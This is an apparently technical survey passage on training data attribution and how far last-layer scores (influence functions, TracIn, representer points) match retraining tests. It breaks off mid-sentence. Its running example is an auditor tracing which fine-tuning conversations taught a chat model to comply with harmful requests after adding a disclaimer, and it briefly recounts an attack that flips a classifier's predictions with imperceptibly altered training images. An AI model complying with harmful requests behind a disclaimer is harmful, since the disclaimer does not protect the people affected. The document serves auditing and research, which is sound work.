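# How far last-layer approximations of training data attribution can be trusted

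## What attribution scores estimate and how they are tested

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example changed a given behaviour of a trained model. A typical method gives every training example a score for one of the model's outputs, positive if the example pushed the model towards that output and negative if it pushed the model away. Engineers use the scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data, choose data for further training, and debug odd answers. On a large language model, the full calculation runs over billions of weights for every example. Many people therefore compute the scores from the output head alone, the final weight matrix, which turns the model's last hidden state into a score for each possible next token. How far such a last-layer attribution score can be trusted depends on what quantity it estimates and how the estimate compares with a direct measurement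 of that quantity.

Suppose an auditor finds that a chat model complies with harmful requests as long as it can attach a disclaimer. The developer fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset) on 200,000 example conversations, and the auditor wants to know which of them caused this behaviour. Attribution researchers call the output or behaviour under investigation the query. The auditor must first express the query as a number, and the simplest choice is the model's loss on one specific harmful reply. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reply, so a low loss means a likely reply.

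Often no single reply captures the behaviour. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source attribution library, describes how to combine several replies into a single query. The auditor samples replies to a prompt that brings the behaviour out, has another language model grade how strongly each one shows it, and weights the replies by their grades.

### The leave-one-out effect

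The most direct meaning of "this example caused that behaviour" is a counterfactual. Write $f(S)$ for the value of the query when the developer trains on the dataset $S$. The leave-one-out effect of an example $z$ is the change in the query when the developer retrains without it:

$$\Delta_z = f(S \setminus \{z\}) - f(S)$$

If $f$ is the loss on the harmful reply, a positive effect means the reply becomes less likely when $z$ is removed, so $z$ was one of its causes.

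Nobody measures this counterfactual for a whole dataset. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) starts from it but sets direct measurement aside as too slow, since it takes one full training run per example. Random variation in training also makes the effect hard to measure. Two runs on identical data end with different weights if they start from different random values or see the examples in a different order, and removing one conversation out of 200,000 may well change the model's output on the query by less than this variation does. In that case, a single pair of runs measures mostly noise, and the experimenter has to average over many pairs.

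*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on a small scale, using GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, and a training set of only 1,024 text sequences. The team picked 50 sequences at random to remove one at a time. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on the full set and 50 models with one sequence missing, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Within each seed, all runs shared the same starting weights and order of examples, so the missing sequence was the only difference. Two scalable attribution methods then ranked the 50 removals, and their rankings had average correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 with the measured effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. Testing all 1,024 sequences in the same way would have taken 51,250 runs. Testing the full corpus of 232,585 text blocks that the same team used elsewhere would take more than 11 million.

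Retraining also requires access that an outside auditor may lack. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) distinguish between being able to rerun the training algorithm, having only saved checkpoints (copies of the weights from partway through training), and having only the finished model. They argue that someone with only the finished model cannot determine what an example contributed to training, but can measure how sensitive the model is to that example now. Their gold standard for this sensitivity is to train the finished model a little further, with and without the example, and average the difference over random orderings of the data.

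Leave-one-out also has a conceptual problem with near-duplicate examples. Suppose the fine-tuning set holds five near-identical conversations in which the assistant adds a disclaimer and then complies. Deleting any one of them changes little, because the model can learn the same behavior from the other four. Each therefore gets a leave-one-out effect near zero, although together they may explain the habit. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) raises this as an objection to the whole leave-one-out counterfactual. The objection matters somewhat for alignment data, where developers often write or generate many variations on one kind of refusal.

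### Removing groups of examples

Removing examples in groups is one way to address both redundancy and the compute needed for retraining. In a leave-k-out test, sometimes called case deletion, the experimenter retrains without the $k$ highest-scoring examples and measures how much the model's result on the query changes. If the scores are good, the change should be much larger than after removing $k$ random examples.

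Li and colleagues also ran this test on the full corpus for ten queries. Each query was the model's perplexity on a passage, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. Removing the 128 top-scoring blocks raised perplexity by about 0.9, removing the top-scoring quarter of the corpus raised it by about 13, and removing the lowest-scoring quarter lowered it by about 4. Li and colleagues note that part of any change comes from training less, because with a fixed number of passes over the data, a smaller dataset also means fewer training steps. This does not affect comparisons between two methods that delete the same number of examples.

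The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, has become the more common test. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced it on the principle that good scores should predict the effect of any change to the training set, including changes chosen without regard to the scores. The experimenter draws random subsets of the training data, each a fixed fraction of the whole, and trains a model on each. The attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the outputs of the retrained models. It compares only the two orderings, so multiplying every score by ten does not change the LDS.

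For example, suppose the query is an output that training examples can increase, such as the probability of the harmful reply, and a method gives examples A, B and C the scores 3, 1 and −2. These examples form three subsets of size two.

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
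| B and C | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0.6 | 3 | 2 |

The differences between predicted and actual rank are 0, −1 and 1, and their squares add up to 2. For $m$ subsets with rank differences $d$, Spearman's formula gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{3 \times 8} = 0.5$$

The method correctly ranked A and B together at the top but reversed the other two subsets. With only three subsets this means very little, because three of the six possible orderings score 0.5 or better, so a random ordering would do as well half the time. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained models suffice when the experimenter averages over enough queries. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that retraining-based metrics usually require hundreds or even thousands of runs, which is why they appear in research papers but are hardly ever used to tune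 a working system.

The misplaced pair could also be due to chance. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.6 are close, and another random seed might swap them. This noise lowers the LDS even for a method whose predictions are right on average, so a low LDS alone does not show that the method is wrong. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines the target as the expected output over training randomness and derives corrections for the noise.

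The LDS is also limited by being linear. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that it evaluates only sums of individual scores. Suppose two conversations teach the same behaviour and either one is enough. The behaviour is then absent if the training data contains neither conversation and fully present if it contains one or both. No pair of individual scores adds up to that pattern, so the LDS would give no credit to a method for modelling the overlap, even perfectly.

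The LDS and the leave-k-out test also measure somewhat different things. The LDS uses random subsets that often contain half the data, so each holds about half of the most important examples, and a good LDS shows that the scores track broad shifts in the training set. The leave-k-out test directly checks the top of the ranking, which is what matters to an auditor who plans to delete the hundred worst conversations.

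### Estimating the effect from gradients

Most attribution methods avoid retraining by using gradients to estimate the direction in which each example moves the model's weights. An example's gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss on that example changes as the weight increases. A training step moves the weights in the opposite direction to lower the loss. If two examples have similar gradients, they move the weights in similar directions, so training on one should lower the loss on the other.

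How far one example moves the weights depends on the curvature of the loss on the other training examples, which is how quickly the gradient of that loss changes as the weights move. Along a sharply curved direction, even a small step away from the trained weights makes the loss rise steeply, so the weights stay close to where they were. Along a flat direction, the loss barely rises, and one example can move the weights a long way. Koh and Liang use the word "resistance" for this effect of the other examples.

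An influence function combines these ingredients. For a training example $z$ and a query $q$ it computes

$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example, $\nabla L(q)$ is the gradient of the loss on the query, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If $z$ counts a tiny amount more in training, the model's best-fitting weights shift by $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ per unit of extra weight on $z$. Removing $z$ from a dataset of $n$ examples changes its weight by $-1/n$, and multiplying the resulting shift by the query's gradient gives the estimated change in the query's loss. So $I(z,q)/n$ is a first-order estimate of the leave-one-out effect, and a positive value means that removing $z$ is estimated to raise the loss on the query.

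The derivation assumes that the loss has only one minimum and that training has reached it. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, meets those conditions. Koh and Liang tested it on handwritten digits by taking the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on a misclassified test image and retraining the model without each one in turn. The actual changes in loss closely matched the predictions. Neural networks have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them, which is why much of the doubt about influence functions on large models arises.

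The other problem is that $H$ is too large to store. It has $p^2$ entries for a model with $p$ weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ for 7 billion weights. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored curvature) replaces each layer's block of the matrix with an approximation built from much smaller matrices, and ignores interactions between layers. A cruder approach is to reduce $p$ by keeping only the last layer. Garima and colleagues did this for an influence-function baseline on a 56-layer image classifier because the whole model's Hessian required too much computation. This in effect treated all the earlier layers as fixed.

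Another way out is to drop $H$ altogether. Gradient similarity scores a training example by the dot product of its gradient with the query's gradient, or by the cosine, which ignores how long the two gradients are. TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, applies the dot product along the training run. One step on example $z$ with step size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$ and so lowers the loss on the query by roughly $\eta\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)$. A negative product means that the step made the query's loss worse. Since nobody keeps the weights from every step, the practical version adds up the products over $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_k$, each with its own step size:

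$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla L(\theta_i, z) \cdot \nabla L(\theta_i, q)$$

On a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the dot-product estimate for single steps and the actual change in loss. This is good evidence for the single-step estimate but weaker evidence for the sum, because using a few checkpoints to stand in for thousands of steps loses accuracy, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes. TracIn also estimates a different quantity from the leave-one-out effect. It attributes to an example the drop in loss at the steps that used it, and leaves out how those steps altered all the later ones.

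Wei and colleagues show that gradient similarity and influence functions can both be seen as approximations of briefly training the finished model further. In their experiments, gradient similarity sometimes approximated this further training well at first, then became less accurate as the training continued. Influence functions were more stable but were never as accurate as gradient similarity at its best.

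The two remaining families of methods need more compute. Unrolled differentiation attaches an adjustable weight to each training example and differentiates the final query through every step of the training run. This captures the later consequences that TracIn omits, but it requires that the run can be replayed. Retraining-based attribution trains models on many random subsets of the data and fits a regression that predicts the query based on which examples were in the subset. Park and colleagues say an accurate fit can take tens or even hundreds of thousands of models, and they designed TRAK, a gradient-based method, as a substitute that needs less compute.

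Many of the experiments on language models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which reduces the computing resources needed for both fine-tuning and attribution. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 16 have about 131,000 in total. Attribution can then use only the gradients of $B$ and $A$, which makes the stored gradients orders of magnitude smaller, as Quirke and colleagues note. But LoRA also complicates last-layer scores, because developers often attach the thin matrices only to the internal layers, as Quirke and colleagues did in their demonstration on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the output head then does not change during fine-tuning.

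### Retraining tests and retrieval tests

The leave-one-out comparison, the leave-k-out test and the LDS are all retraining tests, which measure a causal effect by changing the training data and training again. This takes so much compute that a large part of the literature relies on retrieval tests instead, which need only one trained model. In a retrieval test, some training examples are marked as relevant to the query before scoring starts. These may be sentences that state the fact in question, or examples whose labels the experimenter flipped on purpose. A method does well if it ranks the marked examples near the top. The result is easy to read, for instance as the share of marked examples in the top ten, or as the mean reciprocal rank (the average over queries of 1/r, where r is the rank of the highest-ranked marked example).

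Whether a training example is "relevant" is a human judgement about its content, and a model may have learned from something else. Park and colleagues tested this with a 300-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short encyclopedia abstracts, where labels record which abstracts state which facts. TRAK was much worse at retrieving the labelled abstracts than BM25, a search formula that counts shared words and does not use the model. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.42, against 0.77 for BM25. They then removed the abstracts that each method had picked and fine-tuned again. Accuracy on the facts fell by 34% without TRAK's picks, but by only 10% without BM25's and 12% without all the abstracts labelled as stating the fact.

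So the model could still answer most of the questions without any of the training text labelled as containing the answers. Park and colleagues suggest that the labels may have gaps, though they doubt that gaps alone could produce such a large difference. They also suggest that the model may combine two facts, neither of which counts as an answer alone, or learn from the form of a sentence. For example, it might work out what to call a person from Korea after training on text that shows what to call a person from Bulgaria.

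Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found the same split in a much larger model in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, using 8 billion parameters and 19.6 million candidate sentences. BM25 was again better at retrieval, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.59 against 0.37 for TrackStar, their gradient-based method. Retraining a model of this size was impractical, so they used a test they call a tail-patch, in which they trained the finished model for one extra step on a retrieved sentence and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The average gain was 0.90% for TrackStar's sentences, 0.41% for BM25's and 0.52% for sentences labeled as stating the fact.

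Many of the inspected passages that TrackStar had retrieved from the model's own training corpus shared only a name with the question. For a query about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage described a Californian professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The passage contains nothing about Shumye's death, but it could plausibly help a model guess "Addis Ababa" from the name.

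A tail-patch deserves less trust than retraining. It measures what an example would add at the very end of training rather than what it did during training. It also favors gradient-based scores, since they more or less predict the effect of a single gradient step. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checks tail-patch results against retraining from scratch and finds support for them, but on only four test samples. Park and colleagues' result is firmer because they retrained.

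Retrieval tests can also mislead in the other direction, by overrating methods that rely on surface resemblance. Li and colleagues compared two gradient-based methods with hidden-state similarity on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model. A language model judge rated the top example from hidden-state similarity as more relevant to the query than the top example from one of the gradient methods, 2.83 against 2.49 on a five-point scale. But that gradient method had a much higher tail-patch score, 0.546 against 0.144.

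Li and colleagues also describe a case very close to the auditor's. One fine-tuning conversation asks for a discriminatory monologue under a fictional pretext, and the assistant reasons about safety, adds a disclaimer and writes it. Both gradient methods ranked this conversation first for many queries on sensitive subjects (verbal abuse, a negligence claim, family dynamics) that look nothing like it. Hidden-state similarity did not retrieve it for those queries. Li and colleagues suggest that the model reuses a pattern of complying while adding a disclaimer. This is plausible and the kind of lead an auditor would want, but the evidence is limited to scores and tail-patches. Deleting the conversation and retraining the model would test it.

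Benchmarks that mix several tasks give no clear ranking of methods either. *DATE-LM* (2025), which covers data selection, toxicity filtering and fact tracing, reports that no attribution method is best across the board and that simple baselines sometimes do just as well. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some retrieval benchmarks and trails them on others. The reason can't be identified because the benchmarks differ in corpus, queries and task simultaneously. They therefore fine-tune on invented facts, so that the model can only have learned a fact from the documents that state it. A retrieval test then gives some evidence about cause, at least for the documents as a group. Real alignment data offer no such guarantee, so only retraining can show that the top-ranked examples produced the behaviour.

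## What a last-layer score computes and when it is exact

A last-layer score is gradient similarity, TracIn or an influence function restricted to the output head. The head's gradient has an unusually simple form, which explains why the score takes so little compute and what it leaves out.

### The gradient of the output head

Suppose a language model is about to predict one token. Its earlier layers have turned the text so far into a last hidden state $h$, a vector with $d$ entries. The output head is a matrix $U$ with one row for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, and it computes the scores $z = Uh$. The softmax function turns these into probabilities $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. If the correct token is $y$, the loss is

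$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j$, minus 1 if $j$ is the correct token. Together these derivatives form the residual $r$, which is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else. The weight $U_{jk}$ affects the loss only through $z_j$, where it multiplies $h_k$, so its derivative is $r_j h_k$. The whole gradient is therefore an outer product:

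$$\nabla_U L = r\,h^{\top}$$

For a second prediction with residual $r'$ and hidden state $h'$, the dot product of the two gradients splits into two factors:

$$\sum_{j,k} r_j h_k\, r'_j h'_k = (r \cdot r')\,(h \cdot h')$$

The first factor is large when the model makes similar errors on the two contexts, and the second is large when it represents them similarly. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove the same identity in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* and build an attribution method called RISE on it.

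Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Sure", "Sorry" and "The", and the harmful reply in the query starts with "Sure". If the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the query's residual is (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Three training examples compare with it as follows.

| Training example | Probabilities (Sure, Sorry, The) | Correct token | Residual | Dot product with the query's residual |
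|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | Sure | −0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | Sorry | 0.2, −0.3, 0.1 | −0.21 |
| C | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | Sure | −0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.015 |

If the hidden states of A, B and C all have the same positive dot product with the query's, A counts as a cause of the reply and B counts against it. C teaches the same answer as A, but its score is 46 times smaller because the model already predicts that answer. This is a problem when the auditor has only the finished model, because an example that taught the behaviour early in training may have almost no residual left by the end. Garima and colleagues similarly warn, about gradients in general, that TracIn can give noisy results if it uses only the final model.

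A reply contains many predictions, and its head gradient is the sum of $r_t h_t^{\top}$ over the token positions $t$. The dot product of two replies' head gradients therefore includes a term for every pair of positions, so the tenth token of one reply can match the fiftieth of the other.

The gradient of every fully connected layer has this outer-product form, with the error signal at the layer's output multiplied by the layer's input. For an internal layer, computing the error signal requires a backward pass through all the layers above it. At the head, the error signal is the residual $r$, so a forward pass produces both $r$ and the head's input $h$.

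The head is also small. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 entries, it has about 0.13 billion weights, just under 2% of a 7-billion-parameter model. Ran and colleagues estimate that storing full gradients for 10,000 examples at 16-bit precision would take about 140 terabytes for a model of that size. The head's gradients would take about 2.6 terabytes, and much less if the auditor stores $r$ and $h$ separately, because together they have about 36,000 entries per token. The score leaves out the gradients of the other 98% of the weights, which produce $h$. Some language models, such as GPT-2, also use the head's matrix to turn input tokens into vectors, so in those models $r h^{\top}$ is only part of that matrix's gradient.

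### Three quantities called "last-layer"

Much of the evidence on last-layer scores comes from classifiers, where the head has one row per class and the model makes one prediction per example. With two classes, the residuals contain little information beyond whether two examples share a label and how badly the model fits each. A language-model head has tens of thousands of rows, and a training conversation contributes hundreds of predictions, many of them about common words and punctuation unrelated to the behaviour in question. The algebra is the same, but a result about classification heads may not hold for language-model heads.

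Some papers also use "last-layer" for the similarity of final hidden states, which leaves out the residual. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) uses two versions. One is the dot product of the final-layer hidden states at each document's last token, and the other averages the hidden states over all tokens before taking the dot product.

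Leaving out the residual matters when two examples have different answers to the same prompt. Suppose A and B in the table are conversations with the same harmful prompt, but the assistant complies in A and refuses in B. A language model reads from left to right, so its hidden state just before the reply is the same in both. Hidden-state similarity at that position therefore cannot distinguish them, but the last-layer score gives them opposite signs.

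Schoenegger and Roth measured how far hidden-state similarity agrees with gradient-based scores. They fine-tuned seven base models of up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, using LoRA. For each query, they drew 2,000 random pairs of training documents and fitted a simple classifier that used one method's scores to predict which document of a pair the other method ranked higher. Between a gradient-based method and hidden-state similarity, average accuracy was at most 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is good evidence that hidden-state similarity cannot replace gradient-based scores. The comparison involved no retraining, so it does not show which of the two is closer to the truth. It also does not show how well hidden-state similarity agrees with output-head gradients in particular.

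### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an early attribution method that works entirely in the last layer. It splits a classifier's score for each class into one contribution per training example. The derivation needs two conditions. Training must include a penalty $\lambda \lVert U \rVert^2$ on the size of the head's weights, and it must have reached a point where the gradient for $U$ is zero:

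$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i h_i^{\top} + 2\lambda U = 0$$

Solving for $U$ shows that the head is a weighted sum of the training examples' own gradients. Multiplying it by the query's hidden state $h'$ gives the query's class scores:

$$z' = U h' = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,(h_i \cdot h'), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{r_i}{2\lambda n}$$

Yeh and colleagues call each term of this sum a representer value. It has one entry per class, and a positive entry means the training example raises the query's score for that class. Like the last-layer gradient product, it multiplies a training residual by a hidden-state similarity, but it omits the query's residual, so it explains the class score and not the loss.

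Few trained networks meet both conditions exactly. For an existing network, Yeh and colleagues refit the head with the penalty so that it reproduces the network's original outputs. On an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation between the original and reconstructed outputs was almost 1. Refitting took about 7 seconds, and computing the values of all training images for one test image then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. Garima and colleagues object that the refitted head belongs to a different model, so the values may be unfaithful to the original. The near-perfect correlation addresses this objection only for the model's outputs, because two heads with the same outputs can still depend differently on the training examples.

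Even where the decomposition is exact, a representer value is a training example's share of the query's current class score, and it gives little direct information about the example's leave-one-out effect. Suppose two training examples are identical. They get equal shares of the score, but if the developer removes one and refits the head, the other's residual grows and offsets part of the drop in the score.

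Yeh and colleagues tested the method by flipping 40% of the labels in a car-versus-horse classification task. Checking examples in order of representer value found as many flipped labels as influence functions did, and led to higher test accuracy after correction than influence functions did. But the model was a logistic regression, so there were no earlier layers for the method to ignore. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, says the method's drawback is that it relies on the final layer's representation, while influence functions can use the entire model.

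### When only the head is trained

Restricting the calculation to the head loses nothing if training changes only the head. Developers often train classifiers this way, freezing every layer of a pretrained network except the last. Each example's hidden state is then a fixed list of numbers, and removing a training example can change only $U$. An influence function or TracIn score computed on the head therefore covers every parameter the data could have affected. This applies only to the data that trained the head, since the pretraining data shaped the frozen features.

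Logistic regression is the simplest such model, with the raw inputs in place of hidden states. Koh and Liang's leave-one-out check on handwritten digits was therefore also a test of last-layer influence functions, because the last layer was the whole model. Their classifier had 7,840 weights, one for each combination of 784 pixels and 10 digits, and they trained it on 55,000 images with a penalty on large weights. The influence predictions still closely matched retraining when they replaced the exact inverse-Hessian calculation with an estimate from 50,000 random draws of training images.

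Koh and Liang then took Inception v3, a large pretrained image classifier, froze all but its top layer and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish on 1,800 images. They used influence functions to find tiny pixel changes to a training image that should raise the loss on a chosen test image, and retrained the top layer on the altered data. For 335 of the 591 test images that the model had originally classified correctly, altering one training image, too slightly for a person to see, flipped the prediction. Altering ten flipped the prediction for all but one of the 591. Because these flips came from retraining, they are causal evidence that the scores work on frozen features. But an attacker needs to find only a few training images with a large effect, which is easier than ranking all 1,800 correctly.

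Even when the other layers are frozen, a last-layer score can be wrong, for example because it leaves out the curvature matrix $H$. Koh and Liang show this with a logistic regression that separates images of 1s from images of 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either. Without $H$, every training image with the query's label looks helpful and every image with the other label looks harmful. With $H$, many images with the query's label turn out to be harmful. Leaving out $H$ can cause the same error in a classification head, because many image networks end in hidden states that are never negative.

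Another source of error is that influence functions are first-order estimates. In ordinary linear regression, the exact effect of removing an example is the influence estimate divided by $1 - \ell$, where $\ell$ is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fit depends on that example. Leverages average $p/n$ for $p$ weights and $n$ examples, so the error is tiny when the head has far fewer weights than there are examples, but large when it has nearly as many. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) addresses this high-dimensional case and compares its estimates with the results of retraining logistic regressions without chosen sets of examples.

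LoRA fine-tuning often leaves the head unchanged. The head gradient $r h^{\top}$ can still be computed, but it describes a weight change that never took place. A last-layer score can then predict an example's effect only to the extent that examples with similar head gradients also have similar gradients in the layers that did change.

### When the earlier layers are trained too

A small network shows how the restriction can fail completely. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

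$$f(x) = v \cdot (Wx), \qquad v = (1, 1), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $v$ is the output head and $Wx$ is the last hidden state. The training input is $x = (1, 0)$ and the query input is $x' = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their hidden states are

$$Wx = (1, 0), \qquad Wx' = (0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8,\; 0.8) = (0, 0.8)$$

These are orthogonal, so the last-layer score is 0 regardless of the errors on the two inputs.

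Now train on the example for one step of size $\eta$, with the squared-error loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(f(x) - y)^2$. Write $e = f(x) - y$ for the training error. The gradients are

$$\nabla_v L = e\,Wx = e\,(1, 0), \qquad \nabla_W L = e\,v x^{\top} = e\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The step on $v$ changes the query's output by $-\eta e\,(1,0)\cdot(0,0.8) = 0$. The step on $W$ moves the query's hidden state by $-\eta e\,(0.6, 0.6)$, which changes the query's output by $-1.2\,\eta e$. To first order, the whole change in output comes from the step on $W$.

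With a target of $y = 2$, the training error is −1, and a step of size 0.1 raises the query's output from 0.8 to 0.926. The change in $W$ alone accounts for 0.12 of this rise. The remaining 0.006 comes from changing $v$ and $W$ together, and becomes negligible for smaller steps. If $W$ had been frozen, the output would have stayed at 0.8, and the score of zero would have been correct.

The score can also have the wrong sign. If the query input is (0.5, 0.8), its hidden state is (−0.1, 0.8), and the dot product with the training example's hidden state is −0.1. A step on the head alone would change the query's output by $+0.1\,\eta e$, but the step on all the weights changes it by $-0.9\,\eta e$.

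For any network, the dot product of two full gradients is the head's part plus a part from the weights of all the earlier layers, written $\phi$ here:

$$\nabla L \cdot \nabla L' = (r \cdot r')(h \cdot h') + \nabla_{\phi} L \cdot \nabla_{\phi} L'$$

The second term measures how training on the example changes the query's features, which are the hidden state the model computes for the query. A last-layer score omits this term. Summing last-layer scores over several checkpoints recovers a little of it, because later hidden states reflect earlier changes to the features. In the original example, the dot product of the two hidden states is 0.152 after the step, but the corresponding figure with all weights included is 1.478, so the head still accounts for only about a tenth of the total.

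*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) reports that people implementing the calculation for large networks often restrict it to the last layer without saying so. It also argues that large positive and negative last-layer scores tend to cancel out.

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) measured how much is lost by considering only the last layer when training changes every layer. The study trained 4,000 image networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes. For each photograph, it estimated how much more often networks classified the photograph correctly when they had trained on it than when they had not. The difference was above 25 percentage points for 18,099 photographs.

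They then tried a shortcut that made training 720 times faster. They trained one network on all the data, stored its last hidden state for each photograph, and retrained only a linear classifier on each random subset. The number of photographs above the threshold fell from 18,099 to 38. The retrained layer had more than 200,000 weights, so a lack of capacity probably does not explain the drop. With 70% of the data, the linear classifiers reached 75.8% test accuracy and full networks reached 72.3%. The network trained on all the data reached 75.9%, so the stored features already contained most of what it had learned from the omitted photographs.

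Feldman and Zhang also found 457 pairs of training and test photographs with strong influence under the linear classifiers, but most of these pairs did not look alike. Because they retrained the head instead of estimating its change, errors in gradients or curvature cannot explain the gap. Even a perfect estimate of each photograph's effect on the head would have missed nearly all the memorisation. The gap may well be smaller for a fine-tuned language model, which gets most of its features from pretraining. How much smaller depends on how far fine-tuning changes those features.

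## Text classifiers: last layer against word embeddings

By the early 2020s, researchers who restricted an attribution method to one layer usually chose the last. Garima and colleagues listed "cherry-picking layers" among the three techniques that let TracIn scale to large networks. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the last-layer version TracIn-Last. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues noted that the last layer was also the usual choice for influence functions. They warned that a single layer can give different estimates from the whole model, citing the retrained image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*.

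Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) ran the first direct test on language models in *First is Better Than Last*. They deleted training examples selected using last-layer scores, retrained the model, and compared the effect with that of deleting examples selected using the word embeddings, which are a language model's first layer. All their models were classifiers and none had much more than 100 million weights, so the results describe an earlier generation of language models.

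### The cancellation argument

Every training example updates the same few weights in the output head, and in a classifier many of these updates oppose each other. The gradient of a head weight is $r_j h_k$, where $h_k$ is the value of hidden unit $k$ and the residual $r_j$ is negative for examples of class $j$ and positive for all others. If $h_k$ is positive in most examples, examples of class $j$ raise the weight, the rest lower it, and much of the movement cancels.

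Suppose that during training 505 comments each raise a head weight by one unit and 495 each lower it by one unit. The weight ends up only 10 units from where it started. But it still adds +1 or −1 to the TracIn score of every pair of comments, so all 1,000 comments look equally important for a weight that hardly moved. By contrast, only comments that contain a rare word have a gradient on its embedding. If four of the 1,000 comments contain the word, its embedding adds exactly zero to the scores of the other 996.

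Yeh and colleagues measure this effect with a cancellation ratio for each layer's weights $W$:

$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_{x} \lVert \nabla_W L(x) \rVert}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the sizes of the individual gradients, and the denominator is the size of the net change in $W$. If each gradient is multiplied by its step size, the ratio is 1 when all updates point the same way. For the head weight in the example, it is 1,000 / 10 = 100. Yeh and colleagues argue that weights with a high ratio inflate the scores of many examples at once, which makes it hard to tell the important examples from the rest.

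A high ratio does not by itself make a score wrong, however. If one of the 505 comments is removed, the weight ends up 9 units from its start instead of 10, a change as large as that comment's own push. The removal loses its effect only if the remaining comments compensate as training goes on. Influence functions capture this "resistance" through the curvature matrix, while TracIn leaves it out. In the deletion tests below, an influence function on the head did not do much better than TracIn on the head, which suggests that resistance is not the whole problem.

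### A small network, layer by layer

Yeh and colleagues first studied a small convolutional network, which processes text in short windows of neighbouring words. They trained it on AG News, a set of news items in four classes. The similarity between different examples' gradients was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last, so the last layer's gradients distinguished less between examples. The first layer also had the least cancellation.

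Yeh and colleagues then computed TracIn from different layers and ran deletion tests. The last layer alone did worse than all layers together, while the first layer alone did almost as well as all layers. The last layer's poor result is direct evidence against relying on it alone, at least for this network. They also argue that including weights with heavy cancellation harms the score. The near-tie gives this claim little support, because if it were true, leaving out the later layers should have clearly improved the result.

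The experiment also cannot isolate cancellation as the cause. The first layer of a text classifier differs from the last in depth, size, and how many examples affect each weight, and any of these differences could change the scores. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) later found that cancellation does not reliably predict which layers give good scores.

### TracIn on word embeddings

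The embedding layer is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights, the table has about 23 million entries. Storing a full gradient of that size for every training example would be expensive, but a sentence uses only the rows for its own tokens, and the gradient for every other row is zero. The dot product of two embedding gradients therefore reduces to a sum over the words that both texts contain. For one checkpoint, and leaving out the step size, the score is

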